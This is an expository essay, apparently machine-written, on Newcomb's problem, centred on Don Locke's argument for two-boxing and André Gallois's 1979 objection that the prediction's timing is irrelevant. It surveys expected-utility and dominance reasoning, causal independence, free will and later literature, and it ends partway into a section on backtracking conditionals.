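# Gallois's "How Not to Make a Newcomb Choice" and His Dispute with Don Locke

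## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments it sets against each other

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose when the outcome depends partly on things they don't know. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Philosophers took it up because two arguments, each of which looks plausible on its own, lead to opposite choices.

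Don Locke, whose 1978 paper on Newcomb's problem drew an objection from André Gallois, called its two characters the Predictor and the Chooser. The Predictor has an extraordinary record of forecasting what people will do. The Chooser faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing).

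Before the choice, the Predictor forecasts it. If he expects one-boxing, he puts the million in the opaque box. If he expects two-boxing, he leaves it empty, and he also leaves it empty if he expects the Chooser to toss a coin. The Chooser knows all of this. The payoffs are then:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
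| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most retellings make the $1,000 visible. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's first statement of the problem, but the change does not affect its structure.

### The expected-utility argument

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given that act, and add up the results. To get numbers out of this, one needs a figure for the Predictor's accuracy. Nozick gave none, and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the Predictor's powers. Schmidtz and Wright supply 90%, as do others, and treat each dollar as one unit of utility:

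- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is therefore worth far more on average, and it would still be worth more with a much less accurate Predictor. Let *p* be the probability that he is right, whichever way the Chooser goes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005. At that accuracy each choice is worth $500,500 on average. Any higher accuracy favours one-boxing, so the argument works even if the Predictor is only very slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

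Two-boxing adds $1,000 for certain, but that is only a thousandth of a million. One-boxing therefore has the same expected value as two-boxing if the probability of the million is just 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

Many readers of *Scientific American* did this calculation when the magazine ran the problem in 1973, and thought no puzzle remained. Martin Gardner printed Nozick's response to their letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Nozick noted that the .5005 figure holds only if utility rises in step with money. For someone who needs exactly $1,000 by tonight, the cutoff would be higher. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers simply value money differently. Nozick answered that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem need not disagree about ordinary gambles, which are how one measures such valuations.

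The phrase "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. The calculation uses the probability that the Predictor expected one-boxing, given that the Chooser one-boxes. The philosopher Isaac Levi observed that the phrase could just as naturally mean the probability that the Chooser one-boxes, given that the Predictor expected it. These two probabilities can differ greatly. If a Predictor examines 1,000 people, expects 990 to two-box and 10 to one-box, and is right for nine-tenths of each group, then 108 people one-box (99 who were expected to two-box and 9 who were expected to one-box), and only 9 of the 108 find the million.

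Nozick's own story seems to exclude this. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, points to the passage where Nozick supposes that everyone who took only the opaque box got the million, while all the "shrewdies" who took both got $1,000. Nozick adds that a bystander could sensibly bet at high odds that the next two-boxer will find only $1,000. If payment of the prize money were delayed, the two-boxer himself ought to offer that bet.

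### The dominance argument

The dominance argument doesn't use the Predictor's record. By the time the Chooser acts, the million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. The Chooser doesn't know whether the million is there, but he doesn't need to, because he gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes either way. Two-boxing is therefore said to *dominate* one-boxing.

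Nozick pressed the point by imagining that the opaque box has a transparent back and that a friend of the Chooser sits behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there, and that won't change while he watches. Whatever he sees, he hopes the Chooser will take both boxes, and the Chooser knows this. It's hard to keep this in mind and still turn down the $1,000.

The most common reply in the *Scientific American* letters was that the Predictor would have predicted this reasoning, so anyone persuaded by it ends up with only $1,000. Nozick thought this reply was too simple. The two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and isn't trying to outwit anyone. He argues that if the box is empty, leaving the $1,000 behind would not have filled it.

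According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed cheating or held that something was wrong with the set-up. Counting letters can't settle which argument is defective, and Nozick complained that the two-boxers had barely tried to say where the one-boxers went wrong. He found one exception, the economist William Bamberger, who said that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when he should compare what a single person would get from each option.

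### Probabilistic and causal independence

Dominance reasoning is not always safe. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking argues, "Either I will get cancer or I won't, and in both cases I'd rather have had the pleasure of smoking, so I should smoke." This has the same form as the dominance argument for two boxes, but it is terrible reasoning because smoking causes cancer. The smoker treats whether they get cancer as fixed, whatever they choose, when it is partly a result of the choice.

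So dominance needs a restriction, and the obvious one is that the states of the world be *probabilistically independent* of the available acts, meaning that each state is equally probable whichever act one performs. The proposed rule is to trust dominance when this condition holds, and otherwise to maximise expected utility using the conditional probabilities. Under this rule, the smoker's argument fails because cancer is more probable among smokers. The two-boxer's argument fails too, because with a 90% Predictor the million has a probability of 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Many of the letter writers arrived at this rule by themselves. Nozick had already formulated it in the 1969 essay, and then rejected it because of the following case.

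A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in one's middle thirties. The gene for it is dominant, and S carried only that version, so if S is the father, the son will die of it too. T did not have the gene. There is also a well-confirmed theory that whoever inherits the gene inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son is now deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. Craig sets out the case with these values:

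| | S is the father | T is the father |
|---|---|---|
| Son goes to graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Son plays baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in both columns, but choosing it would be evidence that S is the father. If that evidence is as strong as the Predictor's record, then S is the father with probability 0.9 given that the son studies and 0.1 given that he plays baseball. Graduate school then has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8, and baseball has 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83. Under the proposed rule, the son should therefore choose baseball to avoid the disease, even though whether he carries it was settled at conception.

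Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and that seems right. The son's choice of career changes what he, or anyone watching him, should believe about who his father is, but it doesn't affect who his father is.

Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act *influences* the state. A state is *causally independent* of an act if the act does not influence it, however strongly the two are correlated. If smoking is harmless and a single gene produces both the urge to smoke and cancer, as the statistician R. A. Fisher supposed, the correlation between smoking and cancer could be exactly the same as if smoking caused cancer. Yet Schmidtz and Wright note that giving up cigarettes would then do the smoker no good. Conditional probabilities matter to a decision when they reflect what the act brings about. On the usual reading of Newcomb's problem they don't, because nothing the Chooser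 does affects yesterday's prediction.

Nozick thought the dominance argument depends on the choice having no influence on what is in the opaque box, and not strictly on the contents already being in place. Suppose the Predictor makes his forecast, the Chooser chooses, and somebody then fills the box according to the forecast. The choice still has no influence on the money, so the case for two-boxing looks just as good. But Nozick agreed that one should take only the opaque box if the Predictor literally looks into the future and sees what the Chooser does.

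Nozick favored dominance, but he didn't regard the father case as a proof. In Gardner's column he warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear. He also admitted a flaw in the example in a note to the 1969 essay. If the gene gives people a taste for scholarship, then the son's *preference* for graduate school is already evidence that he carries it, and playing baseball against his own inclination should reassure him very little. The Predictor, by contrast, forecasts the choice itself, and that choice can still be relevant evidence whatever the Chooser notices about his own tastes.

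### Infallible predictors and free choosers

The Predictor described so far is *reliable*, meaning that he is very rarely wrong but could be, whereas an *infallible* predictor cannot be wrong. A perfect record doesn't prove that a predictor is infallible, because a being could get every prediction right and still be capable of error. Craig calls such a being merely "inerrant".

An infallible Predictor makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing worth $1,000, which only widens the gap in the expected-utility argument. Infallibility is a more serious problem for the dominance argument, which compares the two payoffs within each column of the first table. In each column, one of the payoffs requires the Predictor to have made a mistake. If he cannot make mistakes, nobody can get $1,001,000 or nothing. The two-boxer is then comparing a possible outcome with an impossible one, and has to explain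 why that comparison should guide anybody. Some two-boxers accept this burden and take both boxes even when the Predictor is infallible.

Infallibility also raises a doubt about whether the Chooser has a choice at all. Nozick suggested imagining the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains and works out what they will do. If that method could never fail, it would be natural to think that the earlier brain state *determined* the choice, so that no other choice could have followed given that state and the laws of nature. *Compatibilists* hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it, and *incompatibilists* deny this. A compatibilist can accept everything about the brain measurements and still ask which choice is rational. An incompatibilist who accepts that the measurements reveal determining causes must conclude that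 the Chooser isn't free, and may then wonder what the point of advising him is.

Some of the letter writers argued roughly this way, calling the problem inconsistent because it assumes both predictable decisions and genuine choices. Nozick found the argument hard to establish. Predictability doesn't logically imply that anything caused the decision, since a predictor might see ahead in time. Determinism doesn't imply predictability either, because there might be no procedure that could compute the results of the laws of nature.

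Lacking a cause is also not enough to make an act free, since nobody would be responsible for an act that merely happened. Nozick offered compatibilists some encouragement by suggesting that the very fact that an act is better may sometimes cause a person to do it, which seems less threatening to freedom. He called this a hint rather than a theory, and said it is difficult to extend to cases where people act wrongly.

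Don Locke defended taking both boxes in "How to Make a Newcomb Choice", published in the journal *Analysis* in 1978. Part of his argument was that the Predictor's success gives the Chooser reason to doubt that he has any choice. André Gallois objected in the same journal in 1979, in "How not to Make a Newcomb Choice", and Locke answered that year with a two-page note, "Causation, Compatibilism and Newcomb's Paradox".

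## Locke's argument for taking both boxes

Locke advised the Chooser to take both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), he also thought it irrelevant whether an effect can come before its cause. His doubts about the Chooser's freedom appear in two passages that Craig quotes. In one of them, on page 21, Locke supposes that the Predictor is infallible. Once such a being has made his prediction, it is "fixed and unalterable", and he can no longer make the other one. Any choice except the predicted one is then "equally impossible, and in just the same sense". In numbered steps:

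1. The Predictor has already predicted what the Chooser will do.
2. Nobody can now make it the case that he predicted something else.
3. Because the Predictor is infallible, he cannot have predicted one choice if the Chooser makes another.
4. Therefore the Chooser cannot make any choice other than the predicted one.

The other passage, on page 23, relies only on the Predictor's record. He has been right about everyone so far, and no doubt he is right this time too. Locke concludes that there is "every reason to think that I have no choice", or that he has at best "a freedom I am unlikely to exercise".

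These are odd remarks to find in a paper that tells people what to choose. The remarks and the advice can be fitted together as a dilemma, though this is a reconstruction and not something Craig quotes:

- If the Chooser has no choice, advice is idle, because he will do whatever he was going to do.
- If he does have a choice, the contents of the opaque box are fixed whichever way he goes, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

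The only advice that could ever do him any good would then be to take both.

Many people have accepted the "no choice" half of this. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) mentions people who conclude from it that there is no point worrying about the boxes. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, whose 1972 paper Craig quotes, thought the Predictor's existence would imply that free choice is an illusion, but that people must keep acting on it.

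A one-boxer can use the dilemma too. He can agree that advice is pointless if there is no choice, and add that if there is one, the people who take one box get the million. So the "no choice" half favours neither side, and the other half just repeats the dominance argument. Locke's doubts about freedom might still help him answer the one-boxer, who treats the Predictor's record as a reason to take one box. Locke could reply that the record bears on *whether* the chooser has a choice, not on which choice to make.

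### Testing the fatalist argument

A common objection to arguments like the one on page 21 is that they confuse two claims about necessity. Infallibility implies "Necessarily, the Chooser chooses what the Predictor predicted", but not "What the Chooser chooses, he chooses necessarily". Suppose Ann knows that Bob is sitting down. Nobody can know a falsehood, so necessarily, if Ann knows that Bob is sitting, he is sitting. But Bob can still get up, and if he did, Ann would no longer know that he was sitting. Let *P* be the prediction of one-boxing, *C* the act of one-boxing, and □ "necessarily". Then □(*P* → *C*) and *P* together imply *C*, but not □*C*.

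## Gallois's objection and Locke's answer

The inference would be valid if the prediction were necessary, because □(*P* → *C*) and □*P* together imply □*C*. Locke might get □*P* from his premise that the prediction is already in the past when the Chooser acts, and nobody can change the past. So his fatalist argument depends heavily on the prediction coming before the choice. Craig cites Gallois's reply for only one point, which concerns this timing.

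Gallois's five-page paper is not openly available, and there is little second-hand evidence about it. Craig cites it in a footnote, alongside Robert Grandy's "What the Well-Wisher Didn't Know" (1977) and a 1979 paper by David Lewis, for the claim that it is irrelevant whether the prediction precedes the choice. He doesn't say which step of Locke's reasoning Gallois rejects, or which choice Gallois favours. The title, "How not to Make a Newcomb Choice", doesn't settle this either, since it would suit a one-boxer or a two-boxer who thought Locke had given a bad reason for the right choice.

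### Does the prediction have to come first?

Suppose a machine scans the Chooser's brain on Monday, he announces his choice on Tuesday, and he opens whatever he has chosen on Thursday. The payoffs are the usual ones. Only the way the Predictor fills the opaque box varies:

- In the early game, the Predictor reads the scan on Monday night, makes his forecast, and fills the box or leaves it empty.
- In the late game, he leaves the scan in a drawer until Wednesday, then reads it and fills the box according to his forecast. Nobody tells him what the Chooser announced.
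- In the watching game, he ignores the scan, watches the Chooser on Tuesday, and fills the box on Wednesday according to what he saw.

If forecasts from the scan are 90% accurate, the expected utility in the early game is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The figures are the same in the late game, because the scan and the method are the same.

The dominance argument also holds despite the delay. On Tuesday there is no money in the opaque box yet, but Wednesday's forecast will depend on the scan and not on what he announces. Whether or not the million will be put in the box, taking both boxes still brings $1,000 more.

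In the watching game, the argument fails because the Chooser's announcement decides whether the million goes in. One-boxing gets him $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets him $1,000. He could still say, "Either the million will be there or it won't, and I'm $1,000 better off with both boxes in each case," but he would be repeating the smoker's mistake.

| | Day the box gets its contents | Does the choice influence the contents? | Does dominance support two-boxing? |
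|---|---|---|---|
| Early game | Monday | No | Yes |
| Late game | Wednesday | No | Yes |
| Watching game | Wednesday | Yes | No |

The early and late games have the same answer despite their different dates, and the watching game has a different answer from the late game despite having the same dates. So the dominance argument needs causal independence but not an earlier prediction. Nozick had already made this point in 1969 with his variant in which somebody places the money after the choice. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called it "agreed all around" and added in a note that he had not seen anyone dispute it. He pointed out that a prediction need not even come before what it predicts, since people credit new theories with predicting phenomena already observed.

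Formal definitions of causal independence have no dates in them either. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the one that Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave: a state *S* is causally independent of the choice between acts *A* and *B* if and only if *S* would hold if one did *A* exactly when it would hold if one did *B*. In the late game, the million would go in after one-boxing exactly if it would go in after two-boxing. In the watching game, it would go in after one-boxing only. (This reading of "would" keeps Monday's scan as it was. Someone who uses backtracking conditionals, which let the past differ to fit the supposed act, will disagree about the early and late games alike.)

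David Wolpert and Gregory Benford reach the same result about timing by a different argument in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009). They represent the problem with Bayes nets, diagrams of how some variables depend on others, and argue that the two recommendations rest on incompatible nets. The conflict and their resolution of it stay the same even if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice.

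An early date still helps in practice to rule out influence. In the late game, the Chooser has to trust that nobody will tell the Predictor what he announced. Say he gives a probability *q* to a leak, which would turn the late game into the watching game. One-boxing gains him $999,000 if there is a leak and costs him $1,000 if there isn't, so it is the better choice when *q* × 999,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 1,000, that is, when *q* is above 0.001. A committed two-boxer who sees even a 1% chance of a leak should therefore take one box. Thomas Weber built a related idea into a game-theoretic model in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (2016), which the online philosophy archive PhilArchive lists as citing Locke. In Weber's model, a player who doesn't care about risk takes one box or two depending on whether the probability he gives to a certain order of moves passes a threshold.

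The delay also weakens one of Nozick's most persuasive images. In the late game, the friend behind the transparent box has nothing to see on Tuesday, and two-boxing may feel less obvious without him. Lewis allowed that thinking of the million as already there "dramatizes the problem". But if the case for two-boxing depended on that image, a two-boxer would have to change his mind because the Predictor postponed some paperwork until Wednesday, which would be hard to justify.

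Filling the box before the choice does not always make its contents independent of the choice. A Predictor who looks into the future is playing the watching game, except that he fills the box earlier, on Monday, and Nozick agreed that one should take only the opaque box against him. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that looking into the future would require backward causation, running from the choice to the earlier prediction and from there to the money. If so, the choice influences the contents even though they were already in place, and the dominance argument fails.

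Craig denies that backward causation is needed. He holds that the Chooser's act makes a statement about the future true, and that a God who knows all truths knows that one. He quotes James Cargile's remark that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". But the two-boxer can reply that he was worried only about causal influence, so Craig also has to claim that dominance reasoning fails when God's belief depends non-causally on the choice. He does assert this, noting that Nozick used "influence" without much precision.

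### A Newcomb problem with no prediction

Lewis went beyond his point about the dates and argued that nobody needs to predict anything. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process that *could* support a prediction. A machine could do all of this without anyone forming a belief about the Chooser. Lewis's favourite example of such a process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the Chooser in a replica of the Chooser's situation and seeing what it does.

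The easiest replica to find is another person. Suppose two prisoners sit in separate rooms, each with $1,000 in front of him to take or leave, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. Each has the same payoffs as Newcomb's Chooser, with the other prisoner's decision in place of the prediction. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a situation where each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. It doesn't matter who decides first or whether they decide at the same time. If they think alike, each one's decision is evidence about the other's, but neither decision affects the other.

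The replica can also be a poor one. Lewis averaged the probability that the process is right given that the agent takes the $1,000 and the probability that it is right given that he doesn't. The expected-utility argument favours leaving the $1,000 whenever this average is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. The same threshold applies to a Predictor who is equally accurate about both choices, but Lewis's version allows the Predictor to be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers. Lewis would take the $1,000 however reliable the process was, since his choice would not affect whether he got the million.

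### The unalterable prediction

The timing point seems to count against Locke's fatalist argument, though Craig doesn't report that Gallois used it in this way. In the late game with an infallible Predictor, nobody has predicted anything when the Chooser makes his announcement on Tuesday. No prediction is yet "fixed and unalterable", so Locke's argument on page 21 doesn't apply. But the Chooser has the same brain as in the early game, and he weighs the same considerations in the same way. It would be very strange if he lost his freedom because the Predictor opened a drawer on Monday instead of Wednesday.

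By Wednesday the choice is in the past and nobody can alter it. The Predictor is infallible, so he can't make a prediction that differs from it. If Locke's reasoning is good, the Predictor now has no alternative, "in just the same sense" in which the Chooser had none before. Anyone who accepts the argument would have to say that whoever moves second is unfree. That seems to be a fact about the order of events, with little bearing on what either of them is able to do.

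Locke could retreat to a premise that doesn't mention prediction. In both games, the scan and the brain state it recorded already existed on Monday. He could say that if that state and the laws of nature guaranteed the choice, the Chooser had no alternative, no matter when the Predictor read the scan. This is a much better argument, but it depends on determinism, and an incompatibilist could make it about any choice.

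Changing the dates is a weaker reply to the passage on page 23, because that passage relies on the Predictor's record, and a record of correct late forecasts would be just as impressive as a record of correct early ones. Lewis's threshold is a stronger objection to it. With a Predictor who is right 51% of the time, one-boxing has an expected utility of $510,000 and two-boxing has $491,000, so the two arguments still conflict. Yet nobody would conclude from a 51% record that they have no choice. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on a near-perfect record, whatever such a record shows about freedom.

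This criticism does not affect Locke's advice to take both boxes. The late game removes the past prediction but leaves the dominance argument unchanged, so a two-boxer could accept the whole criticism and drop the fatalism. Craig thought the timing point was useful in theology, where some philosophers hold that God's beliefs about human acts have a special necessity because they are past. He suggested that this necessity would amount only to the independence of God's foreknowledge and future free choices.

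### One cause for the choice and the prediction

Locke's answer to Gallois, "Causation, Compatibilism and Newcomb's Paradox", is on pages 210–211 of the same volume of *Analysis*. Craig cites it beside the remark that the Chooser has every reason to think he has no choice, but does not say what Locke conceded or defended in it. The subjects in Locke's title all arise in one kind of case, where a single earlier state of the Chooser causes both the prediction and the choice.

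Suppose 1,000 people play the early game. The scan finds half of them in a state that inclines people to one-box and half in a state that inclines people to two-box. The Predictor puts the million in the box for everyone in the one-boxing state and for nobody else. Nine-tenths of each group then act as their state inclines them to:

| | Number who one-box, and what each gets | Number who two-box, and what each gets |
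|---|---|---|
| One-boxing state | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing state | 50 get $0 | 450 get $1,000 |

The 500 one-boxers average $900,000 and the 500 two-boxers average $101,000, as in the expected-utility argument. Within each row, though, the two-boxers do $1,000 better. The one-boxers are richer as a group because most of them started in the state the Predictor rewards. If this earlier state is the only connection between the choice and the money, the situation is like Fisher's hypothesis about smoking, and the two-boxer can say that the averages compare groups that mostly started in different states.

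Freedom poses little difficulty here. Even an incompatibilist can call these choices free, because the states incline people without determining what they do, and 100 of the 1,000 people act against their inclination.

The case is harder when the state always determines the choice. All 500 people in the one-boxing state then take one box and get the million, all 500 in the other state take both and get $1,000, and there are no longer groups of 50 who choose against their state. The two-boxer can no longer compare people in the same row who chose differently, so he has to rely on what a one-boxer *would* have got by taking both.

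Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, describes a physical set-up for such a case. The universe is classical and deterministic, and the Predictor is a collection of beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player. They observe the particles in his body precisely enough to work out what he will choose. Despite the title, a two-boxer can describe these observations without backward causation, because the earlier state of the player's body causes both the beings' measurements and his choice.

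Whether a compatibilist can call that choice free depends on how the earlier state produces it. The choice is not free if the state makes the Chooser's hand twitch towards both boxes while he is still thinking. But the state might instead work through his deliberation, so that he finds one argument more convincing, acts on it, and would have acted differently if he had found the other more convincing. Many compatibilists would say that freedom requires nothing more than this, and that a scan nobody shows him does not make him less free.

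An incompatibilist will answer with a version of Locke's improved argument. Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known statement of it in 1975. If determinism is true, the state of the world before a person's birth and the laws of nature together imply everything he does. He can't change that state or those laws, so he can't do anything else. Gallois had entered this debate before he wrote about Locke, with a 1977 article on van Inwagen that is listed in Syracuse University's *André Gallois*. PhilArchive has an entry for van Inwagen's reply in the same volume.

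Compatibilists commonly respond that van Inwagen's argument conflates two abilities. Nobody can *cause* the past or the laws to be different, but a person may be able to do something such that, if he did it, the past or the laws would have been slightly different.

For Newcomb's problem, it matters a lot which of these would have been different. Take someone in the one-boxing state, who in fact takes one box and gets the million, and ask what would have happened if he had taken both:

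- If his brain would have been different already on Monday, the scan would have shown it, and he would have found the opaque box empty.
- If everything would have been the same until a moment before he chose, and then some tiny breach of the laws had tipped him the other way, the scan would have been the same, and he would have got $1,001,000.

The compatibilist can call him free whether or not Monday would have been different had he chosen otherwise. If Monday would have been different, that favours one-boxing, and if it would have been the same, that favours two-boxing. So compatibilism supports one choice over the other only when combined with a view about what would have been different.

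One-boxers have tried to argue for their conclusion from the common cause itself. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's intentions must cohere over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which is effective only if it includes a follow-through after the ball has gone. On their view, a decision is a long process that coheres with the Chooser's other psychological states, and this coherence links it to the prediction through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two boxes is mistaken. A two-boxer can grant the link but question what the final act contributes, since the follow-through is part of a swing that moves the ball, while the Chooser's announcement has no effect on whether the million is in the box.

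Leslie (1991) thought Lewis should have been moved by his own points about replicas. Leslie imagines a person with an exact double in the other half of the universe. If the person throws a stone, the double throws one too, so the person can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone in the right way here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". It is not real causation, but he considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

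Nozick's case of the son and the two possible fathers is awkward for this view if Leslie's notion extends to it. If the gene's effect on the choice of career were unfailing, the son would "quasi-cause" himself to have had a healthy father by playing baseball, and Nozick's complaint that this is wild reasoning would seem as strong as before. Leslie would have to explain why a double is different from a gene.

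Determinism can be just as serious a problem for the two-boxer. Consider a bet on this statement: "The state of the world on Monday determined that the Chooser would pick the red card today." The red card pays $1 if the statement is true and costs $10 if it is false. The blue card pays $10 if it is true and costs $1 if it is false. Blue is $9 better either way, and nothing the Chooser does today influences Monday. But if determinism holds, the statement is true if he picks red and false if he picks blue. He is then certain to win $1 with red and lose $1 with blue, so picking blue seems plainly foolish.

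Arif Ahmed has used cases of this kind against causal decision theory, the family of theories that evaluate an act by what it would bring about and that usually recommend two-boxing. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon examines a response by Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson, who want to escape Ahmed's counterexamples, keep a form of compatibilism, and still take both boxes in every Newcomb problem. Solomon thinks their proposal does well on the first two aims but doubts that it can always support two-boxing. The difficulty is clear if an infallible Predictor works from Monday's brain state. A two-boxer who sensibly picks the red card has let his choice be guided by what it implies about Monday, and he must explain why he won't do the same when a million dollars is at stake.

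## The dispute among the early defences of one box and two

Others had doubted the Chooser's freedom before Locke did, and not all of them favoured two-boxing. In 1972 Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit called free choice an illusion that people have to act on, and they recommended one-boxing. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), they urged Nozick, then a lukewarm two-boxer, to "join the millionaires' club".

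Bar-Hillel and Margalit's premise is close to Locke's, so their disagreement with him must have another source. Telling people to behave as if they were free doesn't tell them how a free person should reason. Locke's Chooser takes the contents of the opaque box as fixed and compares his payoffs in each case. Craig cites Bar-Hillel and Margalit among the writers who allow dominance reasoning only if the states are both probabilistically and causally independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, that leaves only the expected-utility argument. Nozick had rejected a similar rule because of the case of the son and his two possible fathers. Bar-Hillel and Margalit need to answer that case, and they can't do so by raising doubts about freedom.

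In a letter that Gardner printed, the novelist Isaac Asimov gave a different reason for taking both boxes. He called himself a determinist, but said that any worthy human being would prefer to have free will. By two-boxing he would be gambling that God is not omniscient, and he would willingly give up a million dollars to do so. This adds the satisfaction of defiance, a payoff that isn't in the table. Nozick remarked that nobody had written in with the opposite argument, that one-boxing either wins the million or proves the Being fallible, and either would be nice.

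### Could there be such a Predictor?

George Schlesinger kept free choice and rejected the infallible Predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1974 that the arguments for one box and for two were equally good. By 1980 he was arguing that an infallible, omniscient predictor can't exist. The two positions fit together if equally good arguments for incompatible choices are a sign that the set-up is flawed.

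One of his arguments uses Nozick's friend behind the transparent box. A well-informed well-wisher always advises what is in the Chooser's best interests, and this one hopes the Chooser will take both boxes. If one-boxing were right, it would not be in the Chooser's best interests to do what is in his best interests, which is a contradiction. Craig replies that the friend isn't well informed enough, and that if he sees the million, he should conclude that the Chooser is about to take one box and be glad. But the two-boxer can ask what the friend would lose if the Chooser took the $1,000 too, and Craig's answer depends on the claim that the million would then not have been there.

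Schlesinger also imagined a judge who looks into the boxes before the choice. If the judge tells the Chooser what is in them, the Chooser can try to make the prediction false. Philosophers call this sort of manoeuvre *bilking*, which means waiting for the supposed effect of a later event and then preventing that event. The Predictor can still be right about a Chooser who takes both boxes whatever he hears, by leaving out the million. But no prediction can come true of a Chooser who takes both boxes on hearing that the million is there and only one on hearing that it isn't.

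So there can't be an infallible Predictor whose predictions always reach people like that. But nobody tells Newcomb's Chooser what is in the box. Schlesinger thought the argument worked even if the judge kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems right to object that what the judge knows can't influence the decision if he keeps it to himself.

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, called the characters the seer and the player, and cut the prize to $10,000 because he wasn't sure a million would be a blessing. This change raises the accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff from 50.05% to 55%. He thought the causal story that would justify taking one box was backward causation, which a seer would need to look into the future. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes his verdict that the problem as people intend it "is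 of a kind that simply cannot occur".

A rough argument for this verdict, which need not be Mackie's own, goes through the possible explanations of the seer's record. If the choice causes the prediction, the player should obviously take one box. If the seer has merely been lucky, the record is no guide to the next game and the player should take both. If an earlier state determines both the choice and the prediction, an incompatibilist will say the player has no free choice. But this argument leaves out brain states that only *incline* people towards a choice, and both of the original arguments still apply in that case.

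### Gibbard and Harper's conditionals

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued for taking both boxes, and their argument didn't rely on any doubt about freedom. They thought a rational person should ask of each available act, "What would happen if I did it?" Dorst traces this approach to Robert Stalnaker in 1972 and treats their paper as its first in-depth presentation.

In one of their examples, King Solomon is considering adultery. He learns that charismatic kings seldom face revolts and uncharismatic ones often do. Charisma is purely genetic, and adultery is evidence of lacking it. Solomon would be pleased to learn that he was about to refrain, since that would suggest his throne was safe. But refraining wouldn't make it safer, so Gibbard and Harper say it would be irrational to refrain for that reason. They measure an act's utility by its "genuine expected efficacy" in producing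 what the agent wants, not by how welcome the news of the act would be.

Gibbard and Harper replace the conditional probabilities in the expected-utility argument with the probabilities of conditionals, such as "If I took one box, the million would be there." Suppose the Chooser gives probability *m* to the million's being in the box. If his choice has no influence on that, he should give the same probability *m* to its being there if he took one box and to its being there if he took both:

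- One-boxing: $1,000,000 × *m*
- Two-boxing: $1,000,000 × *m* + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't matter. This is the dominance argument again, now with a general account of why the correlation between choices and payoffs shouldn't count. Locke's doubts about freedom gave him no such account. Two-boxers still end up poorer. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that the game rewards irrationality, and Craig finds the same reply in Locke.

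### Horgan and backtracking

The dispute depends on what "if I took one box" means. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an everyday example of a backtracking conditional. A man who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight says, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." If he is known to be obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, the conditional sounds true, even though getting up early doesn't cause him to have gone to bed early.

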